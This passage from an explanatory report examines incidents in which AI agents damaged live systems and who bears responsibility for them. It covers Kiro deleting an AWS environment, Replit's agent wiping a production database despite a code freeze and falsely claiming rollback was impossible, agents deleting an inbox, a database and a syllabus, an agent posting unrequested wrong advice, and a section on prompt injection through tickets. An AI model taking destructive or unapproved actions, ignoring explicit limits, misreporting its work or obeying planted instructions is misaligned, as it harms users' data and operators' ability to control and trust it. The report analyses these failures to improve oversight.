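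Meta told the attorney general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code, which should have compared the two email addresses. This is a narrow description of the tool, because checking who is asking is a central part of account recovery, even if separate code does it. Engadget also reports researchers' claims that the attack worked on accounts with two-factor authentication, which Meta's letter contradicts. Meta's count can't show who is right, because it includes only accounts without that protection.

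Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the abuse, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users prove their identity. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

A support worker using the same faulty system could also have sent links to strangers, and impostors deceived help desks long before AI. But a worker who could see the registered address could have noticed the mismatch, and hundreds of mismatches a day might have prompted staff to discuss the problem. Meta didn't say in its letter whether the model could see that address. If it couldn't, the model had no way to catch the mismatch, and the missing check explains the whole incident.

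### Amazon's Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent deal with a problem in a live system. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* bases its account on four people familiar with the matter. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Amazon says the engineer in this case had broader permissions than expected.

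Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the newspaper's sources. For 13 hours, customers could not use Cost Explorer, which shows them what they spend on AWS. Amazon calls this an "extremely limited event" that affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Neither side explains how engineers first noticed the fault. Amazon wrote an internal review, and the public learned of the incident when employees talked to the press.

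Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role with overly broad permissions and denies that AI was the cause. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". Both accounts could be true. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so broad permissions alone don't explain why nobody stopped the deletion. Either the engineer approved it or the agent didn't need to ask.

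Afterwards Amazon trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could happen with any tool or with a manual change. An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but the Financial Times reports that a second person would normally have had to approve such a change, and the engineers didn't require this for the agent. It is harder to judge whether Kiro was wrong to delete and recreate the environment, because rebuilding is sometimes the right repair and Amazon hasn't disclosed the original fault.

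The employees also described an earlier disruption, which The Decoder and the Financial Times link to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. It then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are consistent only if the earlier disruption affected something outside AWS.

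Software without a language model has caused worse failures. An AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many customers' sites offline, including ChatGPT. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

Replit sells a service that builds software from a user's written instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent was working on the development version, which is used for trying out changes, but it could also reach the production database, which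 held the live data.

The agent deleted the production data. When Lemkin questioned it about what it had done and asked about restoring the data, it told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data by hand anyway, so the lasting damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. Lemkin made the deletion public on X on 18 July.

In its statement about the rollback, the agent falsely claimed that the damage was permanent, whereas most of the false reports in earlier sections were claims of success. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and lost the data for good.

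Many news reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". Tom's Hardware also quotes its admission that it had violated explicit instructions, and reports that it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. A language model generated these answers when a user demanded an explanation, so they are poor evidence of why it issued the command. The broken instruction and the missing data are facts that don't depend on those answers.

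Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

A human developer with the same access could have deleted the same data, most likely by confusing the two databases, but would have been much less likely to do so after agreeing to change nothing. This makes the case the clearest example of a wrong decision by a model. Yet most of Masad's remedies limit the effects of a wrong decision. The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing enforced it.

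Two later cases suggest that agents other than Replit's have the same weakness. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, said that an agent had started deleting her email even though she had told it to check with her before acting. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* says the agent deleted her whole inbox, while Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* says it nearly did.

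*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Anthropic makes Claude, the model behind the agent, but Mallett wrongly says it operates Cursor. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* adds that the agent deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway to get past an obstacle. Live monitoring could hardly have stopped a deletion that fast.

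### Wrong advice on an internal forum

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent could post on the forum, but the incident didn't depend on the agent having access to the data that Meta later exposed.

The agent posted its answer without the engineer's permission, and the answer was wrong. An employee followed it, and the resulting change gave engineers unauthorised access to large amounts of company and user data for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but a spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the incident led to a security review, but press accounts don't say what alerted the company or what it changed afterwards.

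Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that the engineer who relied on the answer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or making other checks. Clayton also pointed out that a label identified the author as a bot. But posting in public without being told to was an action, and it meant the engineer who had consulted the agent had no chance to check the answer before others relied on it.

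A colleague could easily have given the same bad advice. The agent had the lowest of the four levels of authority, where a person carries out every change. The data was still exposed because that person had enough access to expose it and the change was not tested first. A service desk that limits its agent to advice therefore still has to check how technicians act on that advice, particularly when it concerns access rights.

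### A television season and a disputed cause

Outsiders may learn little about an incident, as a case from October 2026 shows. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server shortly before the finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* disappeared. Nobody has said publicly what Mastiff asked the agent to do.

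According to the newspaper's sources, the agent deleted the season. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edited episodes had failed, so the team has to edit everything again. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027. Reports don't cover who found the files missing or what Mastiff has changed since.

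TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. That could mean an editor deleted the files by mistake, or somebody gave an agent permission to delete them. Digital Trends reports that the programme director didn't entirely rule out AI involvement. The case is better evidence about backups than about agents, because anyone with permission to delete those files could have done the same harm.

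A backup limited the damage in a smaller case in November. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. This time the agent's report was accurate, and Baude recovered the files from the online storage service Dropbox.

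### Which cause did the harm?

| Case | Wrong decision by the model | Excessive permissions | Missing check | Could a person with the same access have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram resets | Unclear | Arguably, since the tool could send a link to any address | Nothing compared the email addresses | Yes, but probably more slowly |
| Cost Explorer | Probable | Yes, by Amazon's own account | No second person approved the deletion | Yes, but normally only after a colleague's approval |
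| Replit | Yes | Yes, a development agent could alter live data | Nothing enforced the freeze | Yes, most likely by accident |
| Meta's forum | Yes | Not the agent's, but possibly the employee's | Nobody tested the advice | Yes, easily |
| Television season | Unknown | Probable, if an agent did it | The backup failed | Yes |

The five cases can't show that missing checks matter more than bad decisions, even though the fourth column has an entry in every row. People hear about an incident only if it got past whatever checks existed, so an investigator can nearly always name a missing check that would have stopped it. If a policy check blocks an agent's bad decisions every day, that agent never appears in such a table.

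After the incidents, Amazon added peer review, Replit separated its databases, and Meta promised to repair the email check. All three remedies limit or test actions regardless of what the model decides. The models may still be partly to blame, but a company can remove a permission quickly, while nobody knows how to make a language model obey every instruction.

Asking whether a person could have done the same harm helps to find permissions and checks that would be inadequate for anyone. But a yes is a poor defence of an agent, because it doesn't show how often each would do the harm. Suppose an engineer would wrongly delete a live environment once in 10,000 repairs and an agent once in 500. At a company with 1,000 repairs a year, engineers would cause one deletion every ten years and agents would cause two every year, though either could cause one. Amazon told the Financial Times that it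 had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but it published no figures. Futurism reports that Amazon's managers said in a March 2026 meeting that "gen-AI assisted changes" were disrupting its online shop, which at least suggests that the company was worried about how often this happened there.

Each party also has an interest in which cause is accepted. Amazon sells Kiro, so blaming "user error" protects its product, and an engineer who approved a bad command may prefer to blame the tool. Their explanations can also matter in lawsuits, another reason to check logs and configuration records before accepting anyone's account.

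### When the ticket itself misleads the agent

The Instagram attackers simply asked for a reset. A service-desk agent is also vulnerable to a less obvious attack, prompt injection, in which the text it is supposed to process contains instructions and the model follows them. This can happen because language models receive both their instructions and the material they process as text, and don't always distinguish between the two.

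Much of the text a service desk handles comes from outside the organization. A supplier's email can become a ticket automatically, and an employee may forward a stranger's message. An instruction planted in that text can do little if the agent reading it can only search help articles, but if the agent has an administrator's permissions, whoever wrote the instruction may in effect be able to use them. TechTarget reports that in November 2025 a researcher at the security company AppOmni found ServiceNow's Now Assist agents vulnerable to prompt injection when customers had configured them incorrectly, and that ServiceNow responded by updating its documentation on correct setup.

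The three causes apply here too. The model makes the wrong decision when it follows the planted instruction, the agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do, and a check on what the ticket's author is entitled to could still stop the agent.

Security specialists largely agree on the need for caution, but they would start in different places. In IT Brew's *How to protect the self-service portal from vulnerabilities*, Vijay Rayapati, chief executive of the service-desk software company Atomicwork, says that support desks "have always been an attack surface" and that organisations should get control of identity first. Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode warns about automated password resets and would rather use AI for licences and permissions, because staff can quickly revoke a mistake. This is sound for licences but riskier for permissions, since revoking access doesn't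 undo what someone has already read.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how often agents harm live systems. Calculating one would require counts of both the harmful actions and all the actions agents took, and the available figures leave out at least the total.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, including a product for controlling agents. The collection can show what kinds of damage occur, but calculating how often they occur would also require knowing how many actions agents took in total.

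The public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. The account takeovers at Meta became public through researchers' posts and breach notices to state authorities, the service interruption at Amazon through employees who talked to a newspaper, and the database deletion at Replit through an angry customer with a public following. Less visible harm, such as access granted to the wrong employee, may never become public.

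Surveys have different problems. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, reports a finding that TechRadar tags with the name of Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. According to the headline, the agents affected the firms' business or customers. Unless the question defines "rogue" tightly, a firm could say yes because of one badly worded email or a deleted database. The figure is also a share of firms, so a firm whose agents made a single mistake in ten million actions counts the same as one whose agents fail every day.

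ITPro cites a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, in which 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 32% said agents had downloaded inappropriate data. ITPro gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. An agent that accessed an unauthorised system may have broken a rule, or its owner may have given it working credentials and forgotten to write the rule down.

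Some figures that appear beside warnings about agents measure broader problems. IT Brew's article on AI self-service cites a report by the security company Sophos, in which 71% of organisations had suffered an identity-related breach in the previous year. That figure covers every kind of identity breach, including ordinary stolen passwords, so readers can't tell from it whether an AI service desk makes a breach more likely.

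## Who is responsible when an agent causes an outage or a security breach?

This question contains four others, which can have different answers: who carried out the action, who must answer for it inside the organisation, who pays for the damage, and whom a regulator holds to account. For example, when Amazon blamed "user error" for the deletion by Kiro, it described who caused the interruption but didn't settle who should answer for a set-up in which one engineer's error could delete a live environment.

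An invented case, adapted from the earlier example of a branch office behind a firewall, helps distinguish the four. A bank in the EU pays an outside company (the provider) to run its service desk, and the provider uses an AI agent licensed from a software vendor. The firewall is blocking staff at a branch from the loan system. The agent proposes a rule to let them through, but the rule is so broad that it admits any address on the internet. A technician at the provider approves it in 11 seconds. The branch regains access and the agent closes the ticket. Nine days later, an intruder gets in through the opening and copies the records of 40,000 customers.

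| Question | Answer in the firewall case |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the action? | The agent wrote and ran the command, and the technician approved it. The intruder stole the data |
| Who must answer for it inside the bank? | The owner of the loan system, though other people have to explain their own decisions |
| Who pays? | Mostly the bank, unless its contract with the provider has a high limit on damages |
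| Whom does a regulator hold to account? | The bank and its board, and possibly the provider |

### Who carried out the action?

Logs should establish who is responsible for an outage or breach. Alexander Feick of eSentire told ITPro that they need to show who or what started the work, the evidence, the changes, and which checks the work passed.

In the firewall case, those records are split among three companies. The bank has the firewall's log, which shows a command from the agent's account. The provider has the ticket and the technician's approval. The vendor has a record of the model's input before it proposed the rule, and knows whether the model was updated the night before. If the contracts don't entitle the bank to the other companies' records, it may never learn whether the agent misread the ticket or followed a badly written instruction from the provider.

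### Who answers for it inside the organisation?

Many organisations assign work with a chart that separates the people responsible for doing a task from the one person accountable for the result. An agent can do the work, but it can't lose its job, pay compensation or give evidence in court, so the accountable owner has to be a person. For an agent that changes live systems, accountability usually involves four roles.

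| Role | What this person or team decides | What they would have to explain in the firewall case |
|---|---|---|
| Service owner | How much risk the service can take, and who may change it | Why a routine branch ticket could expose the loan system |
| Agent owner | Which actions the agent may take, and when to switch it off | Why the agent could edit firewall rules at all |
| Approver | Whether one proposed action goes ahead | What she saw and knew when she approved the rule |
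| Security team | The rules for security controls, and how to watch for intrusions | Why nobody noticed the open rule for nine days |

The service owner is the best person to hold accountable for the damage, because she answers for the loan system whether an agent, a technician or a contractor changes it. The agent owner answers for the agent's conduct on every service it touches. One person doing both jobs in a large organisation would need to know how much downtime is acceptable for every system the agent could restart.

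Outsourcing complicates responsibility because the agent owner works for the provider. The bank can't discipline her, and her employer may reward her for closing tickets quickly. The bank therefore needs its own named person who can limit the agent's permissions on the bank's systems and block its account without asking the provider. Otherwise, the service owner would have to answer for an agent she couldn't stop.

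An agent can also be left without an owner, because its account doesn't expire when its owner changes jobs. A sensible rule is that an agent without a current owner keeps its read-only access but loses its permission to change anything until it has a new owner.

### Do organisations know who owns their agents?

A 2025 survey suggests that many workers don't know who is responsible when an agent fails. Asana, which sells work management software, surveyed 2,025 office-based "knowledge workers" in the US and the UK that August, according to HR Dive. The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work* reports that 33% said no human was responsible or weren't sure, 22% named the end user, 20% the IT team and 9% whoever built the agent. In the UK, 39% said nobody was responsible or didn't know, according to Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'*.

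The UK answers also suggest one reason for the confusion. Only 18% of companies measure AI mistakes, and 26% let staff build agents without approval. If an employee builds an agent to sort his team's access requests and then leaves, IT may not know the agent exists until it fails.

Asana's own page, *State of AI at Work 2025* (2025), adds that 33% of "AI Scalers", the organisations Asana holds up as a model, have clear agreements on which tasks belong to people and which to AI, compared with 13% of the rest.

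These figures measure what workers believe. A company may have named an owner for each agent without telling the staff, but that owner is of little use to workers who can't find out who it is when their agent deletes a shared folder.

*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) reports a Wharton School survey of about 800 senior decision-makers at US companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 60% said their company had a chief AI officer or similar role, 31% said it planned to create one, and 7% said it had no such plan. ITPro cites the survey for the claim that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI. That is roughly the share of companies without a chief AI officer, but most of them planned to appoint one, and a chief AI officer may have nothing to do with a faulty firewall rule.

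The survey found that the largest companies, with at least $2 billion in revenue, were the least likely to have a chief AI officer (46%). It also asked who was responsible for the company's generative AI strategy. Of the respondents, 61% named one existing team, usually the IT leadership, and 26% named a specific executive. Neither question was about an agent's mistakes, so the survey can't show how many companies have someone accountable for them.

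More recent surveys suggest that use has grown faster than oversight. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that 30% of respondents said agents were already part of their workflows, up from 13% a year earlier, while 52% still had a limited understanding of what agents are. In Salesforce's *Three Quarters of ANZ Knowledge Workers Embrace AI Agents*, a survey of 2,132 workers in Australia and New Zealand, 38% said their top concern about autonomous AI was a lack of accountability when it makes mistakes, the most common answer.

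### The person who clicked "Approve"

When nobody has agreed in advance who is responsible, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, where public attention centred on the pilots' errors more than on the automation that had shaped them.

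A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows that a person overseeing an automated system can face criminal charges when it fails, and why blame is rarely simple to assign. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had not adequately guarded against the complacency that such a job produces.

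The technician in the firewall case is in a weaker position than Vasquez was. Suppose she answers 240 prompts in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes, between calls. The prompt reads "Allow branch to reach loan system?", and she has to open a second screen to see the rule's actual scope. Spending eleven seconds on it is not unusually careless, because reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues typically spent only a few seconds longer when they saw just a short description. After the theft, though, the log contains her name next to "approved" but not the name of the manager who decided that first-line staff could approve firewall rules.

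Her share of the blame should depend on whether she could see the rule's scope, had time to read it, knew enough to judge it and was free to refuse. If any of these conditions was missing, the people who designed the approval step are more to blame than she is. An organisation shouldn't promise approvers that they will never face consequences, since some would then read even less. If a prompt had warned her plainly that the rule would open the loan system to the whole internet, and she'd had ten minutes and a direct line to the security team, most of the blame would be hers.

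### What the contracts cover

The bank has no contract with the vendor, but it can claim from the provider, and the provider can claim from the vendor. Each contract will normally limit the damages.

Standard terms for software and AI services restrict the vendor's liability. Microsoft's Customer Agreement limits its liability for a subscription to what the customer paid for the product in the 12 months before the incident, and it excludes lost profits and business interruption. The commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 also set the general limit at 12 months' fees. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

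Vendors also disclaim responsibility for what a model produces. Anthropic's terms, for example, make the customer responsible for judging whether an output suits its purpose, including whether a person should review it first. That is reasonable for a draft email that somebody reads before sending. But when an agent runs a command, the output takes effect immediately, so the customer can judge it beforehand only by approving each action or adding a policy check before it runs. A customer that lets the agent act alone may in effect have accepted the risk of every command.

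Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal claims, are narrower than they sound. The best-known ones for AI, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, protect customers against claims that an output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. That protection doesn't help a bank that has lost its customers' records.

In the firewall case, suppose the damage is €6 million. Lost business, which both contracts exclude, accounts for €2.5 million, and the other €3.5 million is the cost of investigating, notifying customers and compensating them. The bank pays the provider €2 million a year, and the provider pays the vendor €300,000. Both contracts cap damages at a year's fees, and both claims succeed in full.

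| Who bears the loss | With caps of one year's fees | If the provider's cap is three years' fees |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | €4.0 million | €2.5 million |
| Provider | €1.7 million | €3.2 million |
| Vendor | €0.3 million | €0.3 million |

Outsourcing contracts often set a separate, higher cap for data breaches, as in the last column. This moves the loss to the provider but not to the vendor, so the company that built the agent bears 5% of the damage in either case. The provider would have to negotiate its own higher cap with the vendor, which a small provider has little chance of getting from a large software company.

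The bank and the provider can use their contract to settle some disputes in advance, which is cheaper than raising the liability cap. They can agree that the provider is responsible for anything the agent does on the bank's systems, as if one of the provider's own technicians had done it. They can also agree which actions the agent may never take, how soon the provider must report a change of model, and how long it must keep the logs.

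### Clorox and the password resets

The clearest example of a client and a provider fighting over such an event did not involve AI. In 2023, a hacker phoned the service desk that the IT company Cognizant ran for Clorox, a US maker of household goods, and asked for an employee's password. Clorox sued Cognizant in California in July 2025 over the attack that followed, and puts its damages at $380 million.

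The lawsuit includes partial transcripts of three calls. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that support staff allegedly complied with the callers' requests without asking for an employee number, a manager's name or any other proof of identity. In one call, the caller says he has no password and the support worker offers to provide one. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025) says that the support desk, which Cognizant ran from 2013 to 2023, was supposed to verify callers through Clorox's own MyID system and notify the relevant people after each reset.

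Cognizant argues that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it performed them reasonably, and that security was Clorox's job. Cyber Daily's *Cognizant calls Clorox’s cyber team ‘inept’, accuses it of shifting blame* (2025) reports that Cognizant also faulted Clorox's own defences. The two positions conflict less on the facts than they seem to, because the companies could both be at fault, Cognizant for handing out a password and Clorox for having a network in which one password does so much damage.

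Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed the intentional misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit continue. In such a ruling, a judge normally decides whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cognizant is at fault.

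The choice of claims matters because of liability caps. California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract can't limit damages for wilful wrongdoing, although it can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. The claim Clorox lost was therefore the kind most likely to get past a cap, if its contract has one. The gross negligence claim remains in the case, and Californian courts are also reluctant to let a company contract out of liability for gross negligence.

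If an agent had reset the passwords, Clorox could make nearly the same arguments. It would point to the missing identity check, using the agent's log as evidence instead of the transcripts. Cognizant could still say that it ran a narrow service, and could add that Clorox had approved the agent's limits. The main differences would be that there was a third company to blame and that negligence might be harder to argue. Courts know roughly what a careful support worker does when a stranger asks for a password, but they have few precedents for how carefully a company should test and restrict an agent.

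### Can a company blame its AI?

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The case was heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the argument to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the chatbot was part of its website and Moffatt had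 no reason to check one page against another. He awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision binds no other court, and it concerned a statement that a customer relied on, whereas the bank's customers never saw the firewall rule. But Rivers's reasoning about who is responsible for the software applies well to the bank. Customers entrusted their records to the bank, and it would gain little by arguing that a chatbot or an agent was acting for itself.

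In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule is Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316. The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule as narrow and notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

It is narrow because it removes one defence and creates no new duty. The claimant must still show that the defendant is liable under existing law. That law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as an analysis by the California Legislature (2025) explains. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

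If the theft led to a lawsuit in California, the statute would cover the bank, the provider and the vendor, since each developed, modified or used the agent. Under it, the provider couldn't argue that nobody was responsible because the agent chose the rule by itself. The companies could still blame each other. For example, the provider could argue that the vendor had changed the model overnight without telling anyone, or that the bank had left an unencrypted database behind a single firewall.

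### What can customers and companies claim in the EU?

The bank's customers have their best claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which treats the bank as the controller of their data and the provider as a processor acting for it. The bank is liable for damage from a breach of its duties unless it proves that it wasn't in any way responsible. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a hacker's involvement isn't enough to prove this, and that fear of misuse can count as damage. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 in damages might be right for a simple loss of control over data. If 10,000 of the 40,000 customers each won that amount, the bank would owe €1 million.

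The revised EU Product Liability Directive appears to offer a way to claim directly against the vendor. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI and programs that run in the cloud. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. The maker can't exclude this liability through a contract with the injured person.

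Hardly any of this would help in the firewall case, because the directive is limited in three ways:

- Only natural persons can claim compensation for their own losses, so the bank and the provider can't.
- It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but not property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes.
- A loss of privacy doesn't by itself give rise to a claim, and neither does a purely financial loss.

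The thief copied the customers' records but did not destroy them. An employee would have a better claim if a defective agent wiped her own phone, which she also used for work, and erased her family photographs. But if the photographs were backed up, she might have little loss to claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on national law.

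### Whom do regulators hold to account?

Regulators mostly start with the organisation that runs the service, and EU rules make it hard for that organisation to pass its responsibility to a supplier.

A bank falls under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. DORA gives a firm's management body, in practice its board, final responsibility for managing its IT risks. A firm that buys IT services from a provider remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. These services include help-desk and first-level support, which are on the official list of services that a firm must record in its register of contracts. The board in the firewall case therefore can't avoid responsibility to its supervisor by blaming the provider.

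DORA also requires the contracts to include certain terms, such as service levels and the provider's duty to help after an incident. For critical or important functions, the bank also needs the right to inspect and audit the provider. Whether the service desk supports such a function depends on which systems it can affect, so letting an agent control the loan system's firewall could bring a previously minor contract under the stricter rules. The bank must notify its supervisor within hours of a major incident, so it depends on the provider to report the incident quickly.

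EU supervisors directly oversee the IT companies they designate as critical to the financial sector. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A small vendor of service-desk agents is unlikely to be designated.

The provider has its own duties under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, as well as medium-sized and larger companies that manage other organisations' IT systems. The provider's management must approve its security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. The measures must cover suppliers, which would include the agent's vendor. National law must allow managers to be held liable if the provider breaks these rules. For a large provider, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

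NIS2 is a directive, so each member state writes it into its own law, and several did this long after the October 2024 deadline. A manager's personal exposure therefore depends on the country. Under both sets of rules, a regulator is more likely to ask whether the board had a reasonable system for controlling the agent than who approved one command. This helps counter the moral crumple zone, because a log with the technician's name on it doesn't show that the board had such a system.

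### When would the AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act sets heavier duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and most service-desk agents fall outside that class. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include resetting passwords, installing software or editing a bank's firewall.

Two entries on the list could still apply to an IT agent. One covers safety components used in running road traffic, energy and water supplies, and critical digital infrastructure such as large cloud services and internet exchange points. An agent that shuts down overheating equipment at a major data centre might qualify. The recitals, which explain how to read the Act, exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

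The entry on employment is easier to meet by accident. It covers systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. Routing a network ticket to the network team doesn't make an agent high-risk, but ranking technicians by how fast they close tickets and giving the hardest cases to the fastest probably does. A company that uses a general-purpose agent this way can also become subject to the duties of the system's provider, which are more demanding than a user's.

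For the uses on this list, the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Organisations that use a high-risk system will then have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep its logs for at least six months. An approver with 11 seconds and half the facts wouldn't meet that standard. The delay doesn't affect DORA, NIS2 or the GDPR, which already cover the firewall case.

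### Do agents create a gap in responsibility?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which no one is responsible. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers and operators can't predict what it will do in a given case, so on his view it would be unjust to blame them. The machine can't bear the blame either.

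Suppose instead that, in the firewall case, the vendor tested the agent thoroughly, the provider restricted it sensibly, the bank checked both, and the technician read the rule, but the fault lay in an interaction that no specialist would have spotted. Then 40,000 people would still have lost control of their data even though everyone took reasonable care.

Critics reply that knowing the general risk is enough, even if nobody foresaw the exact mistake. The bank knew that language models sometimes write overly broad rules, and it let one work on the loan system anyway. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no such gap in responsibility, because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. The real incidents described earlier fit his view better, because Amazon, Replit and Meta could all identify a permission or a check that people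 had got wrong.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also in 2021, made the dispute easier to work through by distinguishing four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, nobody who answers to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next failure. Naming owners and keeping logs can close most of the last three. The first is harder to close and may not always need closing, since many accidents are nobody's fault and compensation can be owed even when nobody is to blame.

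The law does have a narrower gap, though. If a technician carelessly opens the loan system to the internet, her employer usually has to pay for the harm, even if it trained and supervised her well. An agent that makes the same mistake can't be legally negligent, because only a person or a company can be. Someone harmed by it may have to prove that a company was careless in choosing, restricting or supervising the agent.

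Suppose technicians write a dangerously broad rule once in 10,000 changes and an agent does so once in 50,000. A bank that switches to the agent has made a careful choice, and its customers are safer on average. But a customer whose data leaks through the agent's mistake could have a weaker claim in negligence than if a tired technician had made it. The GDPR narrows this difference by making the bank prove that its security was adequate, although a bank that can prove this may owe the customer nothing. A rule that made companies liable for an agent's mistakes as they are for an employee's would remove the difference, and with it the incentive to choose agents because their mistakes are harder to sue over.

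## What evidence should an organisation have before it trusts an agent?

An organisation should have evidence from tests in which the agent had the same authority the organisation plans to give it. A year of correct diagnoses shows that an agent can find faults, but it is weak evidence that the agent can safely restart a server. In their survey of AI for running online services, Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for each system separately from how much authority the system has. Among the language-model systems they audited, none with permission to change anything had completed a controlled test in production.

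### Five grades of evidence

The survey's grades run from E0 to E4. The third column below gives invented service-desk equivalents.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Service-desk equivalent | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept that nobody has tested | A diagram of how an agent would repair VPN faults | Whether it works at all |
| E1 | Results on constructed data or planted faults | The agent repairs faults that testers planted in a copy of the directory | How it copes with real faults |
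| E2 | Replay of real past incidents | The agent proposes a fix for each of last year's VPN tickets | Whether its fixes would have worked |
| E3 | Live use, or a study with users | Technicians consult the agent for three months | Whether tickets turned out better |
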